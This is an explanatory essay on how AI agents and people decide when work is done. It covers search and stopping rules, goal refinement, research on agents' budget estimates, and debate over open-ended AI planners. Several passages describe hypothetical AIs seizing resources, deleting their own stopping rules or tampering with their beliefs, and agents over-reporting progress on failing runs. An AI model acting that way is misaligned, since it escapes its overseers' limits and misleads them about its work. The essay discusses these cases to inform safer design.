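An agent can meet its success criterion and still have a reason to keep working. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued this using the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The system always chooses the action most likely to meet that goal. After it makes and counts the paperclips, its count could be wrong, or its memory of making them could be false. Finite evidence never raises a probability from below 1 to exactly 1, so the system can always become slightly surer by counting again.

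Let δ be the amount by which one more check, with any repair that follows, would raise the chance of success, and let c be the cost of the check on the same scale. The system continues as long as

δ > c

Each recount shrinks the system's remaining doubt, δ, but δ may never reach zero. If the system loses nothing by checking, it never stops. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, the journalist Miles asked Bostrom whether a quota would help, such as 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the system could then recount the thousand paperclips, or build a more accurate counting device the size of a planet. Soares (2017) gave the example of an enchanted broom that has to fill one cauldron. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become surer.

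Deadlines and penalties for using resources weaken the incentive to keep checking and to pursue the other intermediate goals that Bostrom described. But a penalty has to cover everything people care about. A system penalised only for its own electricity use may still use its neighbours' computers, because doing so adds no penalty.

### Ending the work by rule

Another reply is that a program can stop without being certain of anything. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on LessWrong, considers a program that halts once its estimated probability of success passes a threshold, say 99%. The program doesn't have to check that its estimate has really passed 99%, and then check that check. Passing the threshold is enough to trigger the rule, just as a thermostat can switch off the heating without confirming its own reading.

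Commenters on the post objected that a system that can rewrite itself might delete the stopping rule, because stopping serves its goal less well than continuing. If the designer instead makes "be 99% sure" the goal, the system could reach it by tampering with its own beliefs. These objections apply to a system that maximizes something and controls its own program. If an outside program runs the agent in a loop, the threshold holds as long as the agent can't alter that program. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and researchers in several fields have worked out how to do so for different kinds of work.

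### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon, who coined the word "satisfice", described a simple stopping rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The seller of a house sets an acceptance price each day and sells if an offer reaches it. If Xₙ is the value of the nth option and a is the level the searcher aspires to, the rule is to stop at the first n for which

Xₙ ≥ a

If one option in five is good enough, the search takes five options on average. Someone selling a house doesn't need to know what every possible buyer would pay, only what price would be acceptable. But if no buyer will ever pay that price, the search never ends. Simon proposed that people lower their aspirations when good options are hard to find and raise them when good options are easy to find. This makes the search more likely to end, though the final price may then depend more on how long the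 seller could wait than on what the house was worth.

The rule also doesn't restrict how an agent reaches the acceptable level. A plan that makes enough paperclips by seizing a neighboring factory satisfies the rule as well as a modest plan does.

### Searching until another look isn't worth its cost

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed how to calculate the threshold when the searcher knows the costs and the odds. Let X be the unknown value of the next option and c the cost of looking at it. The threshold z, called the reservation price, is the value that satisfies

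c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average improvement from one more look when the searcher already has an option worth z. The searcher keeps looking while the best option so far is worth less than z.

For example, an AI service asks suppliers for offers on behalf of a shop. Each offer would save the shop between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely, and each enquiry costs $2. Then

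2 = (100 − z)² / 200, so z = 80

If the service already has an $80 offer, the next enquiry has a one in five chance of finding a better one. A better offer would be $10 higher on average, so the enquiry is worth exactly its $2 cost. If there are plenty of suppliers, the service makes five enquiries on average and ends with an offer averaging $90. Subtracting the $10 cost of those enquiries leaves $80, which equals z.

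When the options differ, each has its own reservation price. The searcher examines options from the highest reservation price down, and stops when the best find so far exceeds the reservation price of every unexamined option. The resulting order can be surprising. In one of Weitzman's examples, a research department could develop two technologies but would use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
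| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing |
| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest per period | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | about 56 | about 58 |

The department should start with omega, even though alpha looks much better, because success with omega would end the search and failure would still leave alpha available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small, but it shows that an option with a low chance of success can be worth trying early when success would end the search.

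Weitzman's rule requires the searcher to know the distribution of X. If no supplier would save the shop more than $60, a service that holds out for $80 will ask every supplier. If the savings run up to $200, the right threshold is about $172, and the service will usually stop too soon. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) points out that people often lack clear probabilities, especially for complex and unfamiliar choices. A searcher can learn the distribution along the way, and *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

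Other assumptions are harder to relax. Weitzman assumed that earlier options stay available, that one option reveals nothing about the others, and that the searcher can't abandon a project halfway. He warned that the rule does not generalize easily. In research, all three often fail. For example, a failed experiment usually changes what researchers expect from the next one.

### Stopping when improvement gets too slow

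Some work improves a single answer instead of comparing many. A program is an anytime algorithm if a user can interrupt it at any moment and still get an answer, which tends to improve the longer the program runs. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). If q(t) is the quality of the answer after time t, and each unit of time costs k, the best moment to stop is when

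q′(t) = k

where q′(t) is the rate at which quality is still rising. Take a program that plans a delivery route while the driver waits, with quality 1 − exp(−t/10) after t seconds and a cost of 0.02 for each second of delay. Then

exp(−t/10) / 10 = 0.02, so t = 10 × ln 5 ≈ 16

After 16 seconds, the route has 80% of the quality of the best one. Waiting until 30 seconds would raise that to 95%, but the 15-point gain would be smaller than the 28-point penalty for the extra delay.

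Whoever sets the stopping time needs a record of how quality rose in past runs and an estimate of how much quality a unit of time is worth. A moderate error in the record may do little harm. If the route improves half as fast as expected, the best time is about 18 seconds, and stopping at 16 loses only about 1% of the net value. A mistake about the shape of the quality curve is much worse. A search for a proof has no value until it succeeds, so its quality doesn't rise at first, and the rule would end the search immediately.

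In *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001), Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein replaced the fixed curve with probabilities for how good the answer will be after another few seconds, given its quality so far. Their controller checks progress during the run and decides whether to continue, allowing for the time the checks take. It has to estimate the quality of an unfinished answer, which is easy when quality means the length of a route and hard when the answer is a research plan.

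Language models that reason in text before answering have a similar problem. According to *TERMINATOR*, they often keep reasoning long after they first produce their answer, and stopping them at the right point would hardly change their accuracy. That point depends on the task and the model, so the method trains a system to predict it.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

When the work consists of gathering evidence for a decision, the stopping rule can depend on how strong the evidence has become. Abraham Wald gave such a rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester calculates the ratio

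Λ = P(data so far | hypothesis 1) / P(data so far | hypothesis 0)

and continues only while Λ lies between two boundaries:

β / (1 − α) < Λ < (1 − α′) / α, with α′ = β

Here α is the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing hypothesis 1, and β the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing hypothesis 0. The tester chooses hypothesis 1 at the upper boundary and hypothesis 0 at the lower one.

A client might use the test to decide whether a translation service makes serious errors on 5% of pages (hypothesis 0) or on 20% (hypothesis 1). If the client allows a 5% chance of each kind of wrong decision, the boundaries are 1/19 and 19. Each faulty page multiplies Λ by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each sound page multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The client can reject the service if the first three pages are faulty, or accept it if the first 18 are sound. Wald's approximate formulas give an average of 28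 pages if the service is good and 19 if it is bad. A test with a fixed number of pages would need 50 for the same reliability.

The test ends with probability 1, but it isn't certain to end within any fixed number of pages. If the true error rate is about 11%, Λ doesn't tend to drift towards either boundary, so a run can go on for a long time. To guarantee an end, the client has to set a maximum number of pages and decide in advance what to do if the test reaches it.

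The boundaries matter because testers who stop when the results look convincing will be wrong more often than they think. If an ordinary test is designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time, checking the data ten times along the way and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate to about 19%.

Wald's calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same. If the provider switches to a new model after page 15, Λ mixes evidence about two services. Ewan Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) adapted the method to detect such changes. The inspector keeps a running sum of the logarithms of the factors (4 and 0.84 in this example) and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. A high sum raises an alarm. There is no lower boundary, so good results never end the inspection. This method suits the goal of keeping a condition true, where each alarm starts a repair and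 inspection then resumes.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Someone testing software for faults can't count down to zero, because nobody has a list of the faults. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much a search has yet to discover, which Good published in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). The chance that the next observation is of a kind not seen before is about

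f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a tester tries 10,000 random inputs and sees eight kinds of behaviour exactly once, the next input has a chance of about 8 in 10,000, or one in 1,250, of producing something new.

We can see why this works by imagining that any one of the 10,000 inputs had come last. The tester would have seen something new only if no other input had produced the same behaviour, which is true of eight of the inputs.

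The tester can stop when the estimate falls below an agreed level. The formula needs no list of possible behaviours, but it assumes that inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Many modern testing programs break this assumption because they make new inputs by altering old ones that reached new parts of the code. Marcel Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for purely random testing then greatly underestimate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on them might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level.

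The estimate also applies only to the software as tested, and to inputs like those the tester tried. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so the first input they try may trigger a behaviour that had a one in a million chance of appearing in the test. The formula also counts each new kind of behaviour equally, whether it is a misplaced comma or a way to read every customer's password.

### Teaching a model when it knows enough

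All these rules depend on numbers that someone has to supply. When an agent asks questions in ordinary language, the value of the next answer is hard to quantify, so researchers have tried to train the model to judge when to stop. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this for medical diagnosis and mathematics in *CaRT* (Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination).

Asking another question can do harm even if it takes no extra time or money. The project page for *CaRT* gives a simplified example in which a patient reports chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling arms. A model that stops there diagnoses a heart attack. If it also asks about stress, the patient describes sudden episodes of terror, and the model correctly diagnoses a panic attack. If further questioning reveals that the patient's father had a heart attack at 50, the model switches back to the wrong diagnosis.

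Liu and colleagues describe the objective as the expected value of

γᵗ × r

where t is the step at which the model stops, r is the quality of its answer, and γ is a discount factor. There is also a maximum number of steps, T. If γ is 0.95 and the model has a 60% chance of being right now, one more question is worthwhile only if it would raise that chance above about 63%. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) sets up a similar choice between exploring and committing to an answer, with the cost of exploring taken off the value of success.

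For the medical task, the researchers made the training data in four steps.

1. They took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and had a separate model attempt a diagnosis 50 times after each answer. This showed how the success rate changed during the conversation.
2. They looked for points where a single answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. Stopping there was labelled correct.
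3. For each of these, they made a nearly identical conversation with a different last question, chosen so that the success rate stayed below 30%. The correct choice there was to continue.
4. A language model wrote an explanation for each choice, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the results.

Without the pairs, a model can learn a shortcut. Ordinary training on examples taught the model to stop more often as conversations got longer, whatever the patient had said. On new cases, that model did about as well as always asking a fixed number of questions. CaRT did better than that, including on skin conditions it had not trained on, though its advantage there was smaller. In mathematics, CaRT got more problems right with less reasoning.

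It is less clear whether the written explanations help. Liu and colleagues tested the models on 102 conversations, half with the crucial answer and half without it. The untrained model made the right choice 56.7% of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, but adding explanations lowered it to 66.3%. The researchers argue that explanations help the model generalize, since a simple classifier using the model's internal representations scored 77.4% with explanations and 64.5% without. That comparison rests on only about 30 test conversations. The method also needs training cases with known diagnoses, so it can't directly teach a model when to stop on questions that nobody has answered yet.

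### Agents that estimate their own budgets

An agent also has to recognize when it is unlikely to succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five models on solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and running a simulated warehouse. They first let each agent work without a budget and recorded what it did. Then they replayed the record one turn at a time and asked the same model how many more resources it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

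In every combination of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their doubts grew sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved a good deal:

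| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Estimates on successful runs that wrongly said "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Early stopping lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify this loss depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails at 40, and each failure costs $5, for a total of $200. If early stopping halves that cost but loses three successes, it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $33. In a running agent, making the estimates would also use tokens, which would reduce the savings.

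Newer models have replaced all five, and the skill seems partly trainable. Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

### A limit for safety and a judgement of worth

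A budget can be a limit that an agent must not exceed, or an estimate of how much effort the task is worth. Liu and colleagues' objective includes both: T ends the work at a fixed step, however promising the next one looks, and γ requires the benefit of each step to justify the effort. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) sets strict limits on tool calls and tokens, and has the agent divide its remaining calls and tokens among competing lines of reasoning.

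An estimate of what a task is worth should change with the evidence. If a repair proves harder than expected but the shop can't open without it, spending more is sensible. A safety limit, however, is meant to contain the damage when the agent's estimates are wrong, so the agent shouldn't be able to raise it by predicting success. Given the optimism that Lin and colleagues found, an agent on a failing run will often report that it is nearly done. Someone outside the run can still raise the limit after reviewing the work.

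People would also set the spending limit and the stopping point differently. An owner might let an advertising agent spend up to $500 because they could bear to lose that much, but expect it to stop at $120 if further advertisements would bring in less than they cost. If the owner sets only the limit, the agent may treat the whole $500 as money to spend, but if the owner asks only for good judgement, a mistaken forecast could cost far more than $500.

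A limit applies only to the resource it measures. Lin and colleagues distinguish the tokens an agent uses from the money, time and storage space its actions commit. Under a token limit alone, an agent with 1,000 tokens left can still place a million-dollar order.

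## How could an endless objective be divided into tasks that end?

A spending limit can stop an agent that guards a network, but the network will still need guarding. AI services that each finish can do this kind of work only if someone divides the ongoing objective into bounded tasks. There are four common ways to do this.

- Milestones: each task brings about one state on the way to something larger, such as opening a second warehouse.
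- Time windows: each task covers a set period, such as closing the accounts for March.
- Events: a task starts when something particular happens, such as a supplier going bankrupt, and ends when the response is complete.
- Cases: the everyday work arrives in separate units, such as customer complaints, and each unit is a task.

Each way of dividing an endless objective has a drawback. When a list of milestones is finished, someone has to write another. Time windows can repeat indefinitely, but their boundaries are arbitrary. Tasks that wait for an event miss slow changes, because a shop can lose its reputation over five years without any single event that would start a task. Treating each case as a separate task hides patterns. A service can correctly refund fifty customers for the same faulty kettle and still leave it on sale.

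### When the parts add up to the whole

Requirements engineers have a test for whether a set of smaller goals really amounts to a larger one. It comes from KAOS, a method in which engineers start from the purpose of a system and refine it until they can assign each part to one person, device or program. Robert Darimont and Axel van Lamsweerde set out the test in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (1996). Write G for the parent goal, G₁ to Gₙ for the subgoals, and Dom for the assumptions about the world that Zave and Jackson called K. In simplified form, a good refinement meets three conditions:

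- Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊢ G. The subgoals and the assumptions together entail the parent.
- Consistency: the subgoals and the assumptions don't contradict each other.
- No redundancy: without any one of the subgoals, the rest no longer entail the parent.

*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) uses the example of an ambulance service. For every call it responds to, the service must mobilize an ambulance within 3 minutes, and that ambulance must be able to reach the incident within 11 minutes. The subgoals are to file the incident, allocate an ambulance and mobilize it. Limits of one minute per step add up to three minutes, but if each step may take 90 seconds, the crew could meet every limit and still set off after four and a half minutes, so meeting the subgoals would not guarantee meeting the goal.

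They write goals of this kind as

C ⇒ ◊≤d T

which means that whenever C holds, T will hold within the time d. The arrow ⇒ includes an unwritten "always". A single call therefore creates a task that ends within three minutes, while the rule about calls lasts as long as the ambulance service does.

A shop breaks the consistency condition if it requires every security patch within 72 hours but forbids changes to its checkout in December, even though it expects flaws in the checkout all year round. The condition against redundancy is more doubtful for work that protects something. Backups against malicious email would be redundant if a filter stopped every such message, but filters sometimes fail, so some overlap between tasks is useful.

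*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) reports that a university spin-off had applied the KAOS method in about 20 industrial projects, and that engineers had also used it for strategic planning. The models for seven of the projects contained between 56 and 640 goals. Most projects used no formal analysis, and customers judged them mainly by the requirements document. The customers' praise suggests that the method helps people write requirements, but is weak evidence that the subgoals entailed their parent goals.

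Several projects also lacked a simple and precise way to reason about goals that are met in only some percentage of cases. In the ambulance example, if each of the three steps is on time for 95% of calls, all three could be on time for anywhere from 85% to 95% of calls, depending on how often the delays fall on the same calls.

### Looking for obstacles

An obstacle is a condition that could occur and would prevent a goal from being met. Engineers find obstacles by assuming that the goal has failed and working out what could have caused this. Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the example of a goal that reviewers of a scientific paper reply within four weeks. The obstacles they list include a reviewer who has the wrong deadline in mind, a lost request, and an author's file that won't open. The engineers can then weaken the goal by allowing six weeks, add a goal such as sending a reminder after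 three weeks, or give some of the work to someone else.

Obstacles can block a subgoal, but the more troubling ones make the parent goal fail even though every subgoal is met. If the refinement is complete, this can happen only when one of the assumptions in Dom is false. For example, if a caller gives a confused location, the staff can file the incident, allocate the ambulance nearest to the recorded address and send it within three minutes, and it will still arrive too late. Engineers find such an obstacle only if they question the assumption that callers know where they are.

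A standing objective has a further difficulty with completeness. Suppose a condition p has to hold every month, and a task Tₖ secures it for month k. Twelve such tasks entail p for a year and nothing about the month after. To cover every month, the refinement needs the rule "for every k, someone starts and completes Tₖ", and that rule has no end. The months also have to connect. Let Iₖ stand for whatever the work in month k needs at the start, such as money in the bank and recent backups. Then I₁ must hold, and for every k

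Iₖ, Tₖ, Dom ⊢ (p holds in month k) and Iₖ₊₁

So each month's success criterion has to include the state the work leaves things in. The team that put off replacing its worn disk secured p for one month but compromised Iₖ₊₁.

### Running a company

The online shop could divide its work into tasks like these.

| Task | Done when | Deadline | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce cancellations (time window) | Fewer than 6% of members cancel between April and June | 30 June | The finance team, from billing records |
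| Open a second warehouse (milestone) | It ships 500 orders in a day, at least 99% of them correct | 1 September | A manager from the first warehouse |
| Settle a complaint (case) | The customer has a refund, a replacement or a reasoned refusal | Three working days | A supervisor, who rereads one case in twenty |
| Replace a failed supplier (event) | A signed contract covers the same goods at no more than 5% above the old price | 30 days after the failure | The head of purchasing |
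| Close the month's accounts (time window) | The books match the bank's records | The 10th of the next month | An outside accountant |

If "stay in business" means that the shop can always pay its bills, all five tasks can succeed while the shop heads towards bankruptcy, because none of them concerns new customers. The owner can add a task for that, but obstacle analysis will then reveal another obstacle, such as a rise in rent. No task on the list covers whether the shop should still be selling these goods in five years, or which of two good projects to fund when there is only enough money for one.

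### Securing a network

| Task | Done when | Deadline | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a newly announced flaw (event) | Every affected machine on the inventory runs the corrected software | 72 hours after the announcement | A scanner that the patching team doesn't control |
| Investigate an alert (case) | A report gives the cause and the evidence, and any intruder has lost access | Four hours for a first report, two days in all | A second analyst |
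| Close a leaver's accounts (event) | No account in that person's name works | The end of the last working day | The personnel office, which compares its list with the accounts |
| Restore a backup (time window) | A spare machine runs from last night's copy | The last Friday of the month | The owner of the data |
| Prove that a piece of software can't crash (milestone) | A proof checker accepts the proof | Two weeks, after which the attempt ends | The checker for the proof, and a person for the statement |

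The last row describes work that an AI system has recently done on a large scale. Programmers often test a library, a package of code that other programs reuse, by fuzzing it, which means writing a small program that feeds the library many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing can find crashes but can't prove that there are none. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to turn such tests into proofs, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years.

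EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs covering 123 open-source libraries. Claude proved that each compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory that it shouldn't) or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The proofs apply to a model in which each program runs as a single thread on a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory. Rocq, a proof checker, verified them, so nobody has to rely on Claude's own reasoning.

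The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude found no proof for some targets, and Anthropic has published the statements that remain unproved.

These are bounded tasks with an exact criterion, which the libraries' developers had already largely chosen when they wrote the tests. The proofs don't cover code that the tests never reach, programs that run several threads at once, or faulty hardware. They also don't cover most logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools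 detect. For example, a shop's software could show one customer another customer's address without crashing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. It argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove.

Doing all five security tasks perfectly doesn't guarantee a secure network. Someone may have set up a test server and never added it to the inventory, so the patching service doesn't patch it. An intruder with a stolen password may not trigger an alert. The owner can add a monthly search for unlisted machines, but attackers keep inventing methods, so the list of assumptions to question keeps growing.

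### Advancing a research field

For a field such as battery chemistry, the tasks might look like this.

| Task | Done when | Deadline | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a disputed experiment (case) | The laboratory has tested the agreed 40 cells and reported the result, whatever it is | Six months | A statistician with a copy of the plan |
| Build a shared dataset (milestone) | It holds 10,000 measurements within a stated margin of error | One year | A second laboratory, which repeats 100 of them |
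| Review the year's papers on one question (time window) | Every paper found by a stated search has an entry | 31 January | A chemist, who repeats the search and rereads 20 papers |
| Examine a claimed record (event) | An outside laboratory has measured the cell, or its makers have refused to supply one | 60 days after the claim | The editor of the journal |

A funder could complete all four tasks every year without advancing the field if everyone is measuring the wrong material, because none of the tasks includes deciding which questions are worth asking. A strict criterion can also hide a discovery. If one cell behaves oddly, the quickest way to finish the dataset is to discard its readings as errors, though the odd behaviour might be the laboratory's most interesting result.

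Among research tasks, mathematical proofs come closest to dividing perfectly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in 1995. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the proof checker Lean confirmed that the final theorem follows. Lean therefore checked the completeness condition in full, whereas an engineer can usually only argue that it holds. Anthropic also had another program compare the theorem's statement with the standard one, to check that Claude had proved the right theorem. The plan closely followed Wiles's proof, so people had already found the main milestones. Number theory as a whole has no final theorem that such milestones could prove.

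### Who chooses the next task?

In all three examples, something has to keep adding tasks because the objective has no end. If a powerful AI system does this in pursuit of the company's profits or the network's safety, it is the kind of open-ended agent that dividing the objective was meant to replace.

Drexler treats task selection as a normal part of developing AI applications, alongside design, testing and upgrades. He argues that high-level design divides into subtasks that don't need an agent, and that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. For the strategic choices that remain, AI advisers can present options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and people can decide. He thinks competition gives organizations little incentive to hand these decisions to AI systems. That is plausible when decisions are rare, since a shop that chooses its projects once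 a quarter loses little if the owner spends two days thinking about them.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, expects the incentive to be strong. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy, or on how another AI system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate services would then merge into one system, perhaps with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) makes a related economic argument that systems which act for themselves will outcompete systems which only advise people. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees the merged system would be dangerous, and considers this threat more relevant than others. So they disagree mainly about how likely such a system is. Ngo's argument doesn't consider that owners and courts may want a person to be accountable for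 decisions even if that person doesn't improve them. But an executive could formally meet that demand by approving every suggestion, without exercising any real choice.

Ngo's other main objection concerns an overseer, a service that combines the other services to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether the divided overseer could compete with an undivided one. Ngo doubts it could, because many complex tasks don't split cleanly. One example is writing his comments, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote.

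The objection is stronger than the essay example suggests. Writing an essay is a bounded task, and a single service can retain an impression until the essay is done. A company's strategy is a harder case, because the understanding behind it has to last from one task to the next.

Drexler's side partly answers the problem of the endless overseer by separating the part that never ends from the part that makes judgements. A clock that runs for ever but does no planning can start a planning service every Monday, and the service stops by the evening. Whether this is safer than one long-running planner depends largely on how developers score the Monday runs. If they reward each run for the company's profits over ten years, it has an incentive to influence later runs, and the series may behave much like a single agent. If they reward it only for how good the list of tasks looks that Monday, they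 are relying on a surrogate measure, with the usual weaknesses.

There are three main options for who chooses, and owners can combine them.

People can choose the next task if there are few enough options and they understand them well enough to refuse. If AI services finish 400 tasks a day and a manager needs five minutes to choose what follows each one, those choices would take about 33 hours a day. People would have to set priorities and leave the choice of individual tasks to something else. Human review is already a similar bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found over 29,000 possible security flaws in six months, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new. People who choose from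 a list written by an AI system also depend on what the system includes, and Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

A fixed schedule requires no judgement while it runs. Anthropic launched a service that gives open-source projects periodic security scans, and the owner of a network can likewise set the dates for restoring backups and the events that trigger a patch. Someone has to know in advance which tasks will be needed, and revise the list when that changes. A fixed schedule therefore suits routine upkeep much better than strategy or research, where the useful next task often depends on the results of the last one.

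Another AI service can plan the tasks when there are too many decisions for people and too much variety for a fixed schedule. To keep this planner bounded, its owner has to give it a definite product, such as next week's task list, and a deadline. The planner also shouldn't set its own budget, write the criteria for judging its choices, or decide whether it runs again. A person could renew its authority every month, and without a renewal it would start no new tasks. This is a reasonable default for a research programme, where a pause does little damage. If the objective is to defend a network, attackers would continue during the pause, so the owner needs a fixed schedule of patches and backups that carries on when nobody renews the planner.

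## What have organizations learned from turning missions into projects?

Companies, government agencies and charities had to divide endless work among people long before anyone proposed dividing it among AI services. Their managers distinguish projects from operations. The Project Management Institute defines a project as a temporary effort to create a unique product, service or result. An engineering standard quoted in SEBoK's *Project (glossary)* also requires a project to have "defined start and finish criteria". Operations are the repeated work that keeps an organization going, such as paying wages.

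For a city library, building a new branch is a project and running the branch is operations. eCampusOntario's *Project Management (PM) Definition* gives three ways a project can end: the team reaches its goals, someone decides the goals can't be reached, or nobody needs the product any more. UMass Boston's *definition of a project* adds that a finished project has released its resources for other work. By that standard, a building team that has handed over the branch but kept its staff and budget isn't finished. Completing the project doesn't bring the library any closer to the end of its own work, because the new branch will need librarians, heating and repairs for decades.

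### From a mission to a quarter's results

Peter Drucker popularized management by objectives in *The Practice of Management* (1954). LibreTexts' *Management by Objectives* describes a method in which managers and employees agree on common goals, define the results they expect from each person, and use these measures to run the unit and assess individual contributions. Andy Grove developed a variant at the chip maker Intel, now called objectives and key results (OKRs), and the investor John Doerr introduced it to Google in 1999. The objective describes what a team wants to achieve, and the key results are measurable signs that it has done so. Doerr contrasts the two methods in *Measure What Matters* (2018), where he says that teams usually set OKRs every quarter instead of every year, show them to the whole company, and mostly keep them separate from pay.

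The library might work down from its mission like this.

| Level | What the library writes down | When can someone say it is done? |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Help everyone in the city to read well | Never |
| Objective for the year | Make the library a regular part of children's lives in the two districts with the lowest reading scores | On 31 December, as a matter of judgement |
| Key result for April to June | 600 children from those districts borrow at least three books each, up from 400 in the same months last year | On 1 July, from the loan records |
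| Project | Start a book van for five schools in those districts | When the van has visited all five, by 30 April |

Teams often score each key result from 0 to 1 at the end of the quarter. Suppose a library wants to raise the number of children who borrow three books from 400 last year to 600, and 540 do. The library could score this as 540/600, or 0.9. If it counts only the increase over last year, the score is 140/200, or 0.7.

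The meaning of the score depends on the kind of goal. Google distinguishes committed goals, which a team has to meet in full, from aspirational ones, where an average of about 0.7 is a good result. If the 600 is aspirational, it isn't a criterion for "done", and a team that reaches such figures every quarter has aimed too low. The library should say in March which kind of goal it has set, because a team that has fallen short by July will be tempted to call the goal aspirational.

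Each step down the table also relies on an assumption. The library assumes that children read the books they borrow and that doing so makes them better readers, but it can't confirm either from its loan records.

### Does management by objectives work?

In a 1991 review, Robert Rodgers and John Hunter combined 70 studies of management by objectives. Productivity rose in 68 of them and fell in two, with an average gain of more than 40%, according to OpenStax's *Management by Objectives*. The gain averaged 56% where top managers were strongly committed to the method and 6% where they weren't.

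An earlier review gives reason to doubt gains of this size. *Studies in MBO Effectiveness* (Kondrasuk, 1981) examined 185 studies of productivity or job satisfaction and found that the better-designed ones gave the method less support. Only five were well-controlled experiments, and those tended to find it ineffective. Weak designs could easily exaggerate the benefit, because a company may adopt a new management method after a bad year or when a new chief executive arrives, and its productivity might have risen anyway. Top managers committed to the method probably make other improvements too, so the gap between 56% and 6% may not be due to their commitment alone.

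Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, had stronger evidence for a narrower claim. In many of the studies they relied on, researchers gave some people a specific, difficult goal and told others to do their best. By 2002 this research covered more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants. In the meta-analyses they cite, such goals improved performance by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. With an improvement of 0.6, near the middle of that range, the average person with a specific, difficult goal does better than about 73% of those told to do their best.

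In a 1975 field study by Latham and J. James Baldes, logging truck drivers loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight when the company asked them to do their best. After the company set a goal of 94%, the loads rose to about 90%. The criterion suited the job because fuller trucks were most of what the company wanted and the law capped the load. Locke and Latham say their result holds only when people are committed to the goal, can reach it, and have no conflicting goals.

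### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

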